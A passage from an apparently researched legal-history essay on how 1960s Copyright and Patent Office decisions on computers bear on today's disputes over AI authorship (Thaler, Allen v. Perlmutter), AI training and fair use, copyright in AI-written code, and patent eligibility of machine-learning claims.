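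Because CONTU had not yet reported in 1976, the court cited summaries of the commission's meetings between November 1975 and June 1976, in which no member suggested that a computer was an author. This is weak support, since people often leave a possibility unmentioned when nobody has asked about it. The 1980 amendments gave the court somewhat better support. By then CONTU had reported, and Congress changed the provisions on computer programs but not those on authorship. That suggests Congress was content with CONTU's view in 1980, though it cannot prove what an earlier Congress meant.

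The drafting history weakens the inference further. According to the examiners' report, the Librarian sent a comprehensive revision bill to Congress on July 20, 1964, after nine years of work by the Copyright Office. So work on a new statute built around authors was well advanced before Kaminstein published his question about computers. Congress had another twelve years to revise the text, and the legal presumption applies whether or not anyone thought about the question. As history, though, it is hard to believe that members of Congress kept the word "author" to adopt an interpretation about machines.

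The Office helped draft the Act, so arguments from the Act's text are not entirely independent of the Office's views. Perlmutter described the Office as "instrumental in drafting the Act", and staff from the division that wrote the 1965 passage on computers helped redraft the bill that year. If the Act treats machines as tools, that may be partly because people who helped write it saw them that way.

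The assumption that authors are human, however, is much older than the Office's guidance on computers. In 1790, in the first copyright statute, Congress made protection depend on the author's citizenship or residence. Federal appeals courts have refused to treat a monkey, the forces of nature or divine beings as authors. Those judges could have known the Office's manual, but they were hardly relying on its ideas about computers.

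The court would almost certainly have decided *Thaler* the same way on the textual arguments alone. It had already called human authorship the best reading of the Act before it discussed the Office's history, and it wrote that the Office's rule "reinforces" that reading. On this question, the early doctrine therefore did little to cause the modern ruling. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on March 2, 2026, as Mills reports. The denial leaves the decision standing but creates no precedent for the rest of the country.

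The early doctrine has had more influence on cases where a person and a machine both contributed, which the D.C. Circuit did not address. The judges acknowledged that people disagree with how the Office draws the line. The Motion Picture Association, for example, had complained in 2023 that a very broad definition of generative AI could cover tools its members already use to make films. But the court called such disagreements "neither here nor there" in a case about a machine listed as the sole author.

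### *Allen v. Perlmutter*: how much must a person control?

Jason Allen's dispute with the Office is about that line. He applied to register his picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, on September 21, 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. The examiner found out that AI was involved because the picture had won a state art competition and attracted national media attention. Without the prize, the Office might well have registered it by mistake, as the 1965 examiners predicted would happen with some works.

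Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each time, the system produced a grid of four images. He picked one, generated variations of it, and accepted a single image, which he retouched in Photoshop and enlarged with other software. He refused to reveal the prompts, comparing this to explaining a magic trick, but said they covered the subject, tone, colors, composition and style. The examiner found that his edits had added "new creative authorship", but Allen would not limit his claim to them. He sued in September 2024, according to PacerMonitor.

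Allen's main argument compares his work to photography. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photograph can be copyrighted if it expresses the photographer's own conception. Allen argues that Midjourney is a tool like a camera, that an author need not physically make a work, and that he chose the scene, the elements and the tone and refined them more than 600 times. He also argues that chance does not rule out copyright, since photographers have long held copyright in pictures that depended partly on luck. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* records that Professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him.

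The Office answers that Allen supplied ideas, and copyright protects only the way someone expresses an idea. The photographer in *Sarony* posed his subject, chose the costume and arranged the light, so he determined how the picture looked. In the Office's view, Allen was more like a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and sends back several attempts before accepting one. Courts have refused to treat such customers as authors. One was a home builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted. But a person who directs the work closely enough can be an author without touching it. In *Andrien* (1991), an appeals court allowed that a man could be the author of maps that a printer assembled to his detailed instructions, because the printer's work was only transcription.

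The Office rejects the argument from effort because, under Supreme Court precedent, hard work does not create copyright. It takes the number of prompts as a sign that Allen could not control the output. According to Midjourney's documentation, which the Office's lawyers cite, users who ask for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake, and Midjourney fills in at random whatever they leave out. One prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve quite different green owls.

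The argument from these examples is strong for short prompts but weaker for Allen's process. The Office points out that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. But Allen could see what each prompt produced and presumably adjusted the next one in response. The main question in the case is whether this trial and error counts as control. Allen has made that question harder to settle in his favor by withholding his prompts, because nobody can compare what he asked for with what he received.

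The old division between instrument and author does not help much with Allen's picture. The examiners contrasted a computer that is merely an instrument with a machine that has "conceived and executed" a work. On Allen's account, he conceived the picture and Midjourney executed it, a combination they did not provide for. The Office fills the gap by analogy with the law on commissioned works, which comes from disputes between two people and usually credits whoever turns the idea into a finished form. If a human painter does that, someone owns the copyright, but if Midjourney does it, that part of the picture has no author and nobody owns the copyright in it.

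The camera comparison does not clearly work better. A photographer also leaves many details to whatever is in front of the lens. The Office replies that photographers do not own those details either, and cites *Harney v. Sony* (2013), where the court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the subjects' pose, their clothing or the church behind them. That is a good answer to Allen's claim over the whole image, but a less convincing reason to deny him any copyright in the composition of the generated image, if his prompts shaped it.

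The Colorado court does not appear to have ruled. Allen and the Office have each asked for judgment without a trial, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists nothing after the Office's filing of January 2026. News coverage through October also shows no decision. The court is outside the D.C. Circuit, so *Thaler* is persuasive but not binding. Because the Office has asked for deferential review, the judge could uphold the refusal as reasonable on this record without deciding how much control makes someone an author.

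Even a clear ruling might not settle much about current tools, because the Office has told the court that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes another legal fight, over Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon character that someone made with seven prompts. If the Office is right that effort is irrelevant, the difference between seven prompts and 624 should not matter.

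## The record in copyright: registering programs and copying works into computers

The same officials made two other decisions about computers. In May 1964 the Copyright Office agreed to register computer programs, although it doubted that the law covered them. In 1965 it advised Congress not to write a specific rule about copying books and other works into computers. Programs have stayed in the category the Office gave them. The question about copying was left to the courts, which are now deciding it in lawsuits over AI training.

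### Registering programs despite doubt

Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019) traces the policy to 1961, when the aerospace company North American Aviation tried to register a program on magnetic tape. That application was still pending in April 1964, when John Banzhaf, a law student at Columbia, submitted two short programs. A student newspaper had printed one of them, and contributions to newspapers were ordinarily copyrightable. The Copyright Office announced its policy on May 19. It had already registered three programs for General Dynamics, starting with one on neutron diffusion in February 1963.

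The Office doubted whether a program was the "writing of an author" and whether a machine-readable reproduction counted as a "copy". The doubt about copies came from a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the music on it, because people could not read it. George Cary, a senior official, wrote that this reasoning might not apply to punched cards and tape, and that the Office gave applicants the benefit of the doubt wherever possible. But the Office kept refusing to register sound recordings for another eight years because of the same case.

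This practice, the "rule of doubt", was decades old. Mostly IP History's *Registering Generative AI Works for Copyright Under the Rule of Doubt* (2024) quotes the Office's 1950 manual, under which the Office would register material that a court might reasonably protect, even if its staff disagreed. Refusal was drastic at the time because nobody could sue for infringement without a registration. The Office now uses the rule almost only for code its examiners cannot read, and its current manual rules out registering a work merely because a court's decision is uncertain. Mostly IP History suggests reviving the older practice for AI works, so that applicants would receive a certificate without the usual presumption that the copyright is valid.

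The 1964 announcement set three conditions:

1. The work of assembling, selecting, arranging, editing and writing the program had to amount to original authorship.
2. The owner had to have published the program with a copyright notice.
3. The copies sent to the Office had to include a version that people could read, such as a print-out.

The U.S. Copyright Office registered sixteen programs in fiscal 1965. It received thirteen as print-outs, two as sets of punched cards and one on magnetic tape. The applicant with the tape warned that a full print-out would stand about twelve feet high, and the Office accepted the reels with a few printed extracts from the beginning, middle and end. The Office had little experience with computers when it decided how to register programs. Its "first real experience" with the technology, according to its *Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1966), came later,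 when it indexed the congressional hearings on the new copyright bill.

### From office practice to statute and treaty

Congress did not list programs among the works protected by the Copyright Act of 1976, though its committees seemed to assume in their reports that programs qualified. In 1978 CONTU recommended the "continued availability" of copyright for programs and noted that the Copyright Office already registered them.

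The commission's main argument was that a program costs far more to write than to copy, so a developer who cannot stop copying may have to recover the whole cost from the first sale. Copying had mattered less when manufacturers wrote programs for a single machine. By 1978 small firms were writing programs that ran on many machines, and CONTU correctly expected their share of the market to grow.

The novelist John Hersey, in *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, accepted that programmers deserved legal protection but thought copyright was the wrong kind. He would have protected the written stages of a program, but not the form that can control a machine. He compared the finished program to a cam, a shaped piece of metal that makes a drill advance, pause and retract. A cam also embodies instructions, but nobody would call it a literary work. He also noted that successive drafts of the commission's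 report had described machine-readable programs as derivative works, then as literary works, and finally as copies.

Hersey doubted that the industry needed copyright. Owners had registered only 1,205 programs between 1964 and the start of 1977, while the industry was writing about a million a year. IBM and Burroughs accounted for 971 of the registrations. A CONTU-commissioned survey of software companies called the availability of copyright "of monumental insignificance to the industry". These figures show that companies preferred secrecy, as Hersey said, but they are weaker evidence of what companies would need once they sold programs to the public in large numbers.

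Congress followed the majority in 1980. Levine, who had been CONTU's executive director, told members in *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives* that the bill embodied the commission's recommendations on programs. He appears to be the same Arthur Levine who headed a section of the Copyright Office's Examining Division in 1965. The amendment defined a program as instructions used in a computer "in order to bring about a certain result". It also let the owner of a copy load the program, adapt it to run on a particular machine, and make backups. CONTU had proposed giving these rights to any "rightful possessor". Congress changed this to "owner", which lets companies that license software instead of selling copies argue that their customers do not have these rights.

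The early policy probably had more influence here than on the ruling in *Thaler*. Hersey wrote that before the congressional reports, the Register's 1964 letter was the only authority for thinking programs might be copyrightable. CONTU treated protection as something to continue, which put the burden on anyone who wanted to end it. CONTU had real alternatives, including Hersey's cutoff and a suggestion by its vice-chairman, Melville Nimmer, to protect only programs that produce copyrightable output. But Congress might have reached the same result without the Office. A British committee and the World Intellectual Property Organization had recommended nearly identical protection, although a Canadian study had rejected it.

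Treaties now make it very hard for the United States to stop protecting programs as literary works. The 1994 TRIPS agreement requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect programs this way, in both source and object code. A 1996 copyright treaty repeats the literary-works rule. Congress could still repeal the 1980 definition, but ending this protection would break the country's treaty obligations.

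### Fitting a machine part into a literary category

Object code was the first problem. Programmers write source code in a language they can read, and another program, such as a compiler, translates it into object code for the machine. The problem that piano rolls had raised came up again in a 1979 case about a chess computer, described on an Occidental College page. The judge held that a program stored in a chip was not a "copy" because people could not see and read it.

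Franklin Computer then built a clone of the Apple II and copied Apple's programs, including those stored on Apple's chips, as Digital Law Online recounts. In 1982, a trial judge refused to order Franklin to stop. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an appeals court reversed that decision and held that copyright can cover object code, programs on chips, and operating systems. The Copyright Office's 1964 requirement that people be able to read a program still applied to what applicants submitted, but it no longer limited what the law protected.

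A program's function has been harder to deal with, because copyright does not protect a process or method of operation, and a program's purpose is to carry one out. CONTU's answer was that anyone may make a computer do what a copyrighted program does, as long as they write their own program. The commission admitted that the line between a program's expression and its process was hard to draw, said that trying to draw it in 1978 "would be futile", and left the job to federal judges.

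Courts took decades to work out how much of a program copyright protects. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), an appeals court extended protection from the code itself to a program's structure and organization, which risked giving the first company to write a kind of program control over the idea behind it. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), another court told judges to remove ideas, elements dictated by efficiency and public domain material before comparing two programs, which left much less to protect. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a third court held that a spreadsheet's menu commands were a method of operation, which copyright does not protect. The Supreme Court reviewed the case but split evenly, so it set no national rule.

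The problem came up again in *Google v. Oracle*, which concerned interfaces, the parts of a program that other programs or programmers connect to. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from the Java platform for its Android system. These lines, which programmers had already learned to use, name and organize the tasks that Java can perform. While the dispute was still going on, Armstrong (2018) wrote in *Symbols, Systems, and Software as Intellectual Property* that recent decisions had unsettled the view that copyright protects software only narrowly.

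The Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Google v. Oracle* explains that the justices only assumed the code was copyrightable and decided that copying it was fair use, a general defense that excuses some unauthorized copying. The Court therefore left open how far copyright in a program extends, 57 years after the Office called the question doubtful. According to the passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Computer Programs are Different, Says SCOTUS in Landmark Ruling* (2021), fair use has an important role for programs because they "always serve a functional purpose". Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the opinion. As a law professor in 1970, he had published a skeptical article about copyright that dealt partly with programs.

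### Leaving computer copying to general language

The Office took a different approach to copying works into computers. Its 1963 draft of a new statute gave copyright owners an explicit right to control the reproduction of a work in "the programming or operation of an information storage and retrieval system". The Office dropped this clause from the 1964 bill. According to the legislative history that CONTU compiled, Register Kaminstein explained in 1965 that a specific provision might prove "too broad or too narrow" for such a new field. He preferred general terms that could adapt to later uses.

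He had recently seen rules go out of date. In the preface to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Supplementary Register's Report on the General Revision of the U.S. Copyright Law* (1965), he admitted that even the Office's 1961 recommendations "were not flexible and forward-looking enough". But the same report explained that storing a whole work in a computer would be a "reproduction", which needs the owner's permission unless fair use applies. He left the question of when fair use would apply for later.

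The arguments that followed are close to those about AI training. In 1967 a House committee reported that people who wanted to put works into computers freely argued that the technology called for "unrestricted availability of unlimited quantities of copyrighted material". They were willing to pay for output. Copyright owners replied that computers could destroy the market for their works, and that they could enforce their rights only at the input stage. The committee declined to exempt computer uses and hoped the two sides would reach an agreement, possibly through voluntary licenses.

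Some groups then asked for a three-year moratorium on infringement claims over computer uses. Senator John McClellan proposed a compromise that became section 117 of the 1976 Act. It froze copyright owners' rights over computer uses as they stood under the law just before the Act took effect. Nobody knew exactly what those rights were, so a court would first have had to work out how the 1909 statute or state law applied to computers. The Register told Congress in 1974 that both sides had been expressing "fears rather than facts", and that the freeze was "not very desirable" except as a stopgap while CONTU did its study.

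CONTU recommended repealing the freeze, and Congress did so in 1980, almost three years after the freeze took effect. The commission agreed with Kaminstein that putting a work into a computer makes a copy. It said this could be fair use, for example when a researcher makes a concordance (an index of the words in a text) or analyzes a text's syntax. Researchers would have to destroy their copies when the project ended, or get permission to keep them. Congress put none of this in the new section 117, which deals only with programs, so the general law of fair use governs everything else.

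### Fair use and AI training

US judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. In 2025 three federal trial judges applied these factors to AI training and reached different results.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defense of Ross, a company that had used a legal publisher's case summaries to train a competing search tool. Ross relied on earlier rulings that allowed people to copy programs to write compatible ones. Bibas answered that those cases involved code, which the copiers had to copy to reach the unprotected ideas in it. Courts had used fair use to limit the awkward effects of treating programs as literature, and he did not want to extend those rulings to ordinary text.

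Two judges in the same California district ruled for AI developers that June. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about the pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that training harmed their market. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases because a model can flood the market with competing works, an argument Alsup had rejected.

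The Copyright Office took a position between these views, concluding in a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), released that May, that some training would be fair use and some would not. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Office preferred to let the market develop licenses for now, much as the House committee had in 1967. In *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* (2025), Manatt expected the report to have some persuasive authority in court, though it was unclear how much. The Trump administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter as Register within a day of the report's release, but in May 2026 she testified to Congress as Register again.

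It is hard to argue that the Office should have been more specific in 1965. The clause it dropped would probably have made little difference, because its draft also provided for fair use and courts already treat storing a work as copying. An exemption for putting works into computers would have mattered much more, because developers could have argued that a rule written for library catalogs and document searches made training lawful outright. Congress did not adopt one, which left the question open until judges could examine actual models and market evidence. But this also meant that companies copied millions of books before any court had ruled on whether they could.

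### Who owns code that a model writes?

If programs are literary works and authors must be human, code that a model writes on its own has no copyright. *Thaler* and *Allen* both concern pictures, but the human authorship rule has no exception for software. Models now write a lot of code, so the rule could leave most of the code in some commercial programs without copyright.

The programmer may still own part of the result, because the Office's AI guidance lets people claim their creative selection, arrangement and editing of a model's output, much the same activities the Office looked for in programs in 1964. But a copyright in the arrangement does not stop a competitor from copying individual functions that the model wrote. Checking that the code works may take skill and many hours without adding any authorship.

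Programmers who write detailed specifications have a better argument. Since *Apple v. Franklin*, programmers have owned the object code that a compiler produces from their source code, even though they did not write it themselves. They could argue that a model likewise translates their English instructions into code. But a compiler works from a complete program, while a model usually supplies much of the structure and wording. A very detailed specification would leave less for the model to supply. In 1978 CONTU predicted "difficult questions" if people could one day state programs aloud to a computer, but it did not try to answer them.

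An applicant also has to know which parts to disclaim, which may be difficult in a large program that several people and models have edited for years. The Office cannot tell from the code alone who wrote each line, but a defendant in an infringement case would have strong reason to investigate.

Many companies can manage without copyright in all their code. If a program runs only on a company's own servers, customers never receive a copy, and trade secret law and contracts can protect it. Hersey observed in 1978 that the industry already preferred secrecy. Companies that distribute their programs have more to lose, and so do some open-source projects. Certain open-source licenses let anyone reuse code if they share their changes on the same terms. A project enforces that condition through its copyright, so it would have trouble enforcing it against someone who took only the parts an AI model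 had written.

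## The record in patents: programs as mental steps

The Patent Office had much the same doubts about computer programs as the Copyright Office, but it refused to patent them, while the Copyright Office registered them. Wrongly granting a patent would have done more harm than wrongly registering a copyright, because a patent owner can stop even people who came up with the same invention independently, while copyright only prevents copying. In 1968 the Patent Office told examiners to reject programs, partly on the ground that a person could carry out the steps mentally. A court rejected that reasoning within a year, but US examiners now use "mental processes" as a ground for refusing patents again, including patents on machine learning.

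### An office that could not search

A patent ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing. An examiner compares each claim with the prior art (earlier patents, publications and products) to see whether the invention is new and would not have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. The claim must also be eligible, meaning it covers the kind of thing patent law protects. Section 101 of the patent statute lists processes, machines, manufactures and compositions of matter. An examiner can refuse a claim as ineligible without searching any prior art.

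Rejecting program claims as ineligible appealed to a patent office with a large backlog. Sherman (2024), in *A Hybrid Subject Matter*, quotes an examiner who explained in 1968 that rejecting the claims for lack of novelty had become "entirely too involved", while calling them ineligible allowed "summary, no-examination treatment". The examiner blamed a lack of staff, training and prior-art files.

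The Office's attitude had changed quickly. In September 1961 it allowed an application from Charles Prater and James Wei, two engineers at Mobil Oil, for a better way to analyze the output of a mass spectrograph. Their attorney noticed typing errors and filed a corrected version that November. The Office rejected it, though it was almost identical. Sherman reports that by the time examiners read the new version, officials had begun to worry about how many applications on computer programming might be coming.

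President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on the patent system in July 1965, and in December 1966 it advised against patents on programs. *President's Commission on the Patent System*, a page on the campaign wiki End Software Patents, reproduces its reasons. The Patent Office had no way to classify programs and no files to search. The commission thought that even with both, reliable searches would cost too much because people were writing so many programs, and that a patent granted without a search would be little more than a registration.

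The commission added that the industry had grown well without patents and that copyright was already available. The claim about copyright rested on the Copyright Office's doubtful policy of 1964. The commission's membership may also have mattered. IBM and Hewlett-Packard each had an executive on it, while software companies had no member and made no submissions.

### The guidelines of 1966 and 1968

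The Patent Office published draft guidelines in August 1966, four months before the commission reported. The draft treated a program differently depending on how the applicant described it. A program described as a process was ineligible because it was a series of mathematical or mental steps. It could qualify if the applicant described it as a device that controlled changes in a computer's components and so turned a general-purpose machine into a special-purpose one.

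Edward Brenner, the Commissioner of Patents, saw nothing new in the second category. The Office had long accepted looms controlled by punched cards, and he thought it made no difference whether the replaceable part was a card belt, a piano roll or a magnetic tape. This view had a good engineering basis, because companies had been patenting computers with circuits wired for one task since the late 1940s, and a program could make a general-purpose computer do the same task. Software companies asked why an inventor should lose a patent for choosing the cheaper method.

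More than a hundred people attended a hearing on the draft that October, and every speaker opposed it. Bell Laboratories found it too restrictive, while IBM thought it was too broad. The Office never put the draft into force.

A 1967 bill would have followed the commission's advice and excluded programs from patents by statute. Brenner opposed that clause, although his office had helped prepare the bill and was already refusing to patent programs. He said that nobody had an adequate definition of a program and that it was "premature to enact legislation". Congress dropped the clause, but European governments put a similar exclusion into their 1973 patent convention.

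Having told Congress it was too early for a rule, the Office issued one of its own in October 1968. The new guidelines ruled out patents on "computer programming per se", whether an applicant described it as a process or as apparatus. This closed the route that the 1966 draft had left open for devices. Sherman identifies two legal grounds:

- Under the change of state doctrine, a process had to act physically on some substance. The Office took this from an 1876 Supreme Court opinion. A process that transformed a material could therefore still qualify, even if a program controlled it.
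- Under the mental steps doctrine, nobody could patent a process that a person could carry out by thought.

The Office drew the second doctrine from two 1951 decisions, *Abrams* and *Yuan*, by the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which heard appeals from the Office. In *Abrams*, the applicant claimed a way of prospecting for petroleum but disclosed no equipment for some of the key steps, so a person had to do them. The Office was now applying the doctrine to steps that a machine performed, because a person could have performed them.

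### *Prater*: a machine is not a mathematician

Prater and Wei's rejected application let the appeals court consider that extension. A mass spectrograph produces a set of equations that a chemist uses to work out how much of each gas is in a mixture. The two engineers had discovered that some subsets of the equations magnify measurement errors more than others, and that the best subset has the largest determinant, a number calculated from the equations' coefficients. Their application described a machine that represented the coefficients as voltages and could compare the subsets without human help.

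The examiner argued that the method claims also covered a person doing the mathematics mentally and making pencil marks on paper. The court ruled for the engineers in 1968, then agreed to rehear the case at the Office's request.

In the 1969 opinion, which Leagle reproduces, the judges refused the method claims but allowed the apparatus claim. The engineers had admitted that someone could in theory use the method by hand, and had also said that they did not want to own hand calculation. The judges refused the method claims because they were broader than what the engineers regarded as their invention, which broke a different section of the statute, and not because mental steps made them ineligible. The apparatus claim, which included a suitably programmed computer, did not cover hand calculation, because pencil, paper and ruler do nothing unless a person moves them.

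The judges also rejected the change of state doctrine as a misreading of the 1876 opinion, and saw no reason why claims broad enough to cover a programmed computer must be unpatentable. Software companies called the first *Prater* decision a "magna carta", an overstatement given how poorly the method claims later fared.

The Office withdrew its guidelines in October 1969, a year after issuing them, and promised to decide program applications case by case. But Sherman reports that it continued to reject process claims, often as mental steps. When the appeals court kept reversing these rejections, the Office went to the Supreme Court.

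### *Benson*: converting 53

The case it chose concerned a 1963 application by Gary Benson and Arthur Tabbot of Bell Laboratories. They claimed a method for converting numbers from binary-coded decimal to pure binary. In binary-coded decimal, each decimal digit gets its own group of four bits, so 53 becomes

0101 0011

with 0101 standing for 5 and 0011 for 3. In pure binary, the positions of the bits stand for 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and 53 becomes

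110101

because 32 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 53. To get from one form to the other, multiply the first digit by ten and add the second:

- 0101 × 1010 = 110010 (5 × 10 = 50)
- 110010 + 0011 = 110101 (50 + 3 = 53)

A computer can multiply by ten without a multiplication circuit. It shifts a binary number one place to the left to double it, shifts the original three places to multiply it by eight, and adds the two results. For 5, that gives 1010 + 101000 = 110010, or 10 + 40 = 50. Benson and Tabbot claimed a particular sequence of shifts and additions like these.

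Anyone who can add can do the same on paper in under a minute. One of the two claims before the Court included no machine, and the result did not depend on what the number measured. The method therefore looked much more like a rule of arithmetic than Prater and Wei's analysis of gases did.

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for the Office, mainly on grounds of pre-emption. The formula had no substantial practical use except in digital computers, so a patent on using it in computers would in effect be a patent on the formula. The Court also listed "mental processes", along with phenomena of nature and abstract intellectual concepts, among the basic tools of science that nobody can patent. It quoted the presidential commission's passage about missing search files, so an administrative problem from six years earlier became part of the background to its ruling on what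 counts as an invention.

The justices left open the possibility that some programs could be patented. *Computerworld*, a trade magazine, published opposite interpretations of the decision in successive issues. Martin Goetz, who is often credited with the first software patent, for a sorting process, complained that the cases reaching the courts were unrepresentative because they came from industrial companies rather than firms that sold software. His complaint fits Hathaway's point about the order in which disputes reach the courts.

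### From *Flook* to *Alice*

In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a formula for updating the alarm limits in a chemical process. It held that discovering a formula could not support a patent without some other inventive concept in its application. Three years later, in *Diamond v. Diehr*, the Court allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber. The inventors' computer repeatedly recalculated the curing time from the temperature inside the mold and opened the press at the right moment. The equation was well known, but the claim as a whole covered an industrial process that turned raw rubber into a finished product.

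*Diehr* encouraged applicants, and by the mid-1990s the Office had moved far from its 1968 position. The USPTO's *Legal Analysis to Support Proposed Examination Guidelines for Computer-Implemented Inventions* (1995) called the courts' test for claims on mathematical algorithms "of limited value". The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Computer-Related Inventions* (1996) told examiners to ask what the applicant had invented and whether it had a practical application in technology, instead of starting with whether a claim contained a mathematical algorithm. A bare program listing remained ineligible, but a program stored on a disk usually qualified.

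The 1996 guidelines also told examiners to search the prior art thoroughly before deciding whether a claim was eligible. In the 1960s, examiners had rejected claims as ineligible to avoid searching at all. By 1996 the Office was planning automated search tools, and the difficulty of searching, which had helped to produce the old rule, no longer justified it.

The courts then became stricter again. The Supreme Court rejected a patent on hedging financial risk in *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010). The Federal Circuit, which had replaced the old patent appeals court in 1982, considered a method of detecting credit card fraud in *CyberSource v. Retail Decisions* (2011). Relying on *Benson*, it held a claim ineligible because a person could perform its steps in the mind or with pen and paper. The examiner had made a very similar argument against Prater and Wei.

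In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court considered patents on a computerized system in which a third party reduces the risk that one side of a trade will fail to pay. It applied the two-step test from *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012). A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea, a term the Court did not define. If it is, the judge looks for an inventive concept that amounts to significantly more than the idea itself. Using an ordinary computer to carry out the idea is not enough, so Alice, the patent owner, lost.

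### "Mental processes" becomes a named category

Examiners had to apply *Alice* without a definition of "abstract idea." The Office at first gave them summaries of court decisions and a reference sheet of things judges had found abstract. By 2019 there were too many decisions, and courts had called similar inventions abstract in some cases and not in others. Its more than 8,500 examiners and administrative judges needed to reach roughly the same answers.

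In January 2019, the USPTO's *2019 Revised Patent Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance* replaced the comparison of cases with three groups of abstract ideas: mathematical concepts, certain methods of organizing human activity, and mental processes. The guidance traced the rule that mental processes are unpatentable to *Benson*, as quoted in *Mayo*. The USPTO also told examiners that a claim containing an abstract idea still passes the eligibility test if it integrates the idea into a practical application.

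The same document that named the category also made it easier to escape. Refusals for ineligibility, which had risen after *Alice*, then fell. The Office said that it expected all its staff to follow the guidance, though the guidance did not have the force of law. Brooks Kushman's *USPTO Issues Revised Guidance in Effort to Address Patent Eligibility Concerns* (2019), a law firm's alert, noted that the guidance departed in some respects from Federal Circuit case law. That court agreed with the Office in *In re Rudy* (2020) that the guidance is not itself the law of eligibility.

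### How an examiner tests a machine-learning claim

The Office's training material includes a worked example on detecting anomalies with a neural network, which officials set out in the USPTO's *2024 Guidance Update on Patent Subject Matter Eligibility, Including on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One claim covers a method that takes in continuous training data, divides it into discrete values, trains the network with two named algorithms (backpropagation and gradient descent), uses the network to detect and analyze anomalies in a data set, and outputs the results. The examiner goes through these steps:

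1. *Read the claim as broadly as is reasonable.* "Discretizing" could mean nothing more than rounding numbers. The claim puts no limit on how the network finds anomalies or on what the data describe.
2. *Check that it falls within a category in the statute.* It is a series of steps, so it is a process.
3. *Ask whether it recites an abstract idea.* It does. Rounding data and judging whether something is anomalous are things a person can do mentally, and the two training algorithms are mathematical calculations.
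4. *Ask whether the rest of the claim puts the idea to practical use.* What remains is a computer, a network used as a tool, and the collection and output of data. None of it improves a computer or any other technology.
5. *Look for an inventive concept.* Running the same steps on ordinary equipment does not supply one.

The claim therefore fails. Morgan Lewis' *Practical Applications of Recent USPTO Patent Eligibility Examples* reports that the other two claims in the example pass. One, for a chip with physical circuits for the artificial neurons, passes at the third step because it recites no abstract idea.

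The other successful claim is more instructive because it uses the same kind of neural network and also recites abstract ideas. The neural network detects anomalies in network traffic and identifies which ones come from malicious packets (small units of data). The system then drops those packets and blocks further traffic from their source without waiting for a human administrator. The claim passes at the fourth step because, as a whole, it improves network security. Here the analysis leads to an action that changes what a machine does, much as the calculation in *Diehr* led to the press opening.

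Vague drafting can help a claim at the third step. *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101* (Kim, 2025), a deputy commissioner's memo to examiners, contrasts the failed claim with an older example on recognizing faces. The older claim passes because it mentions training a neural network without naming an algorithm, so it "involves" mathematics but doesn't "recite" it. The failed claim "recites" mathematics because it names backpropagation and gradient descent. Developers train nearly all neural networks with those two techniques, so the two claims differ mostly in wording. In World IP Review's *Surviving the new AI prosecution gauntlet*, the attorney Bradford Fritz recommends the face example to applicants as an overlooked tool.

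### The Office loosens and the courts do not

The Federal Circuit first ruled on patents that apply generic machine learning to a new kind of data in *Recentive v. Fox*, on April 18, 2025. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television stations show which programs. It argued that nobody had applied the technology to those tasks before. Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) reports that the court held such patents ineligible if they disclose no improvement to the models. The court did not count retraining a model as new data come in as an improvement, because machine learning ordinarily works that way.

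IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reports that Recentive asked the Supreme Court whether this amounted to a categorical ban that ignored pre-emption, the concern behind *Benson*. The Court declined to hear the case that December.

Meanwhile the Office was telling examiners to reject fewer claims. In his memo of August 4, 2025, Kim wrote that they should not stretch the mental process group to cover steps, in AI or elsewhere, that a person cannot practically perform in the mind. In a close case, they should reject a claim only if it is more likely than not to be ineligible. The word "practically" matters because Prater and Wei had called their method impractical by hand for most uses, and the court still read their claims as covering work done with pencil and paper.

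Mondaq's *The Progressively Well Established Basis for AI Subject Matter Eligibility* quotes an examiner who declined to apply the memo because the Office belongs to the executive branch and "cannot make law". The lawyers who received that reply disputed the examiner's constitutional argument but conceded that the memo was not binding law.

The Office soon used a stronger instrument. *Ex parte Desjardins* concerned a Google DeepMind application on training one model to do a series of tasks. A model that learns a second task often loses its ability to do the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The claimed method adjusts the model's parameters for the new task while protecting its performance on the old one. The Office's appeal board had rejected the claims as ineligible, although the examiner had not raised that objection.

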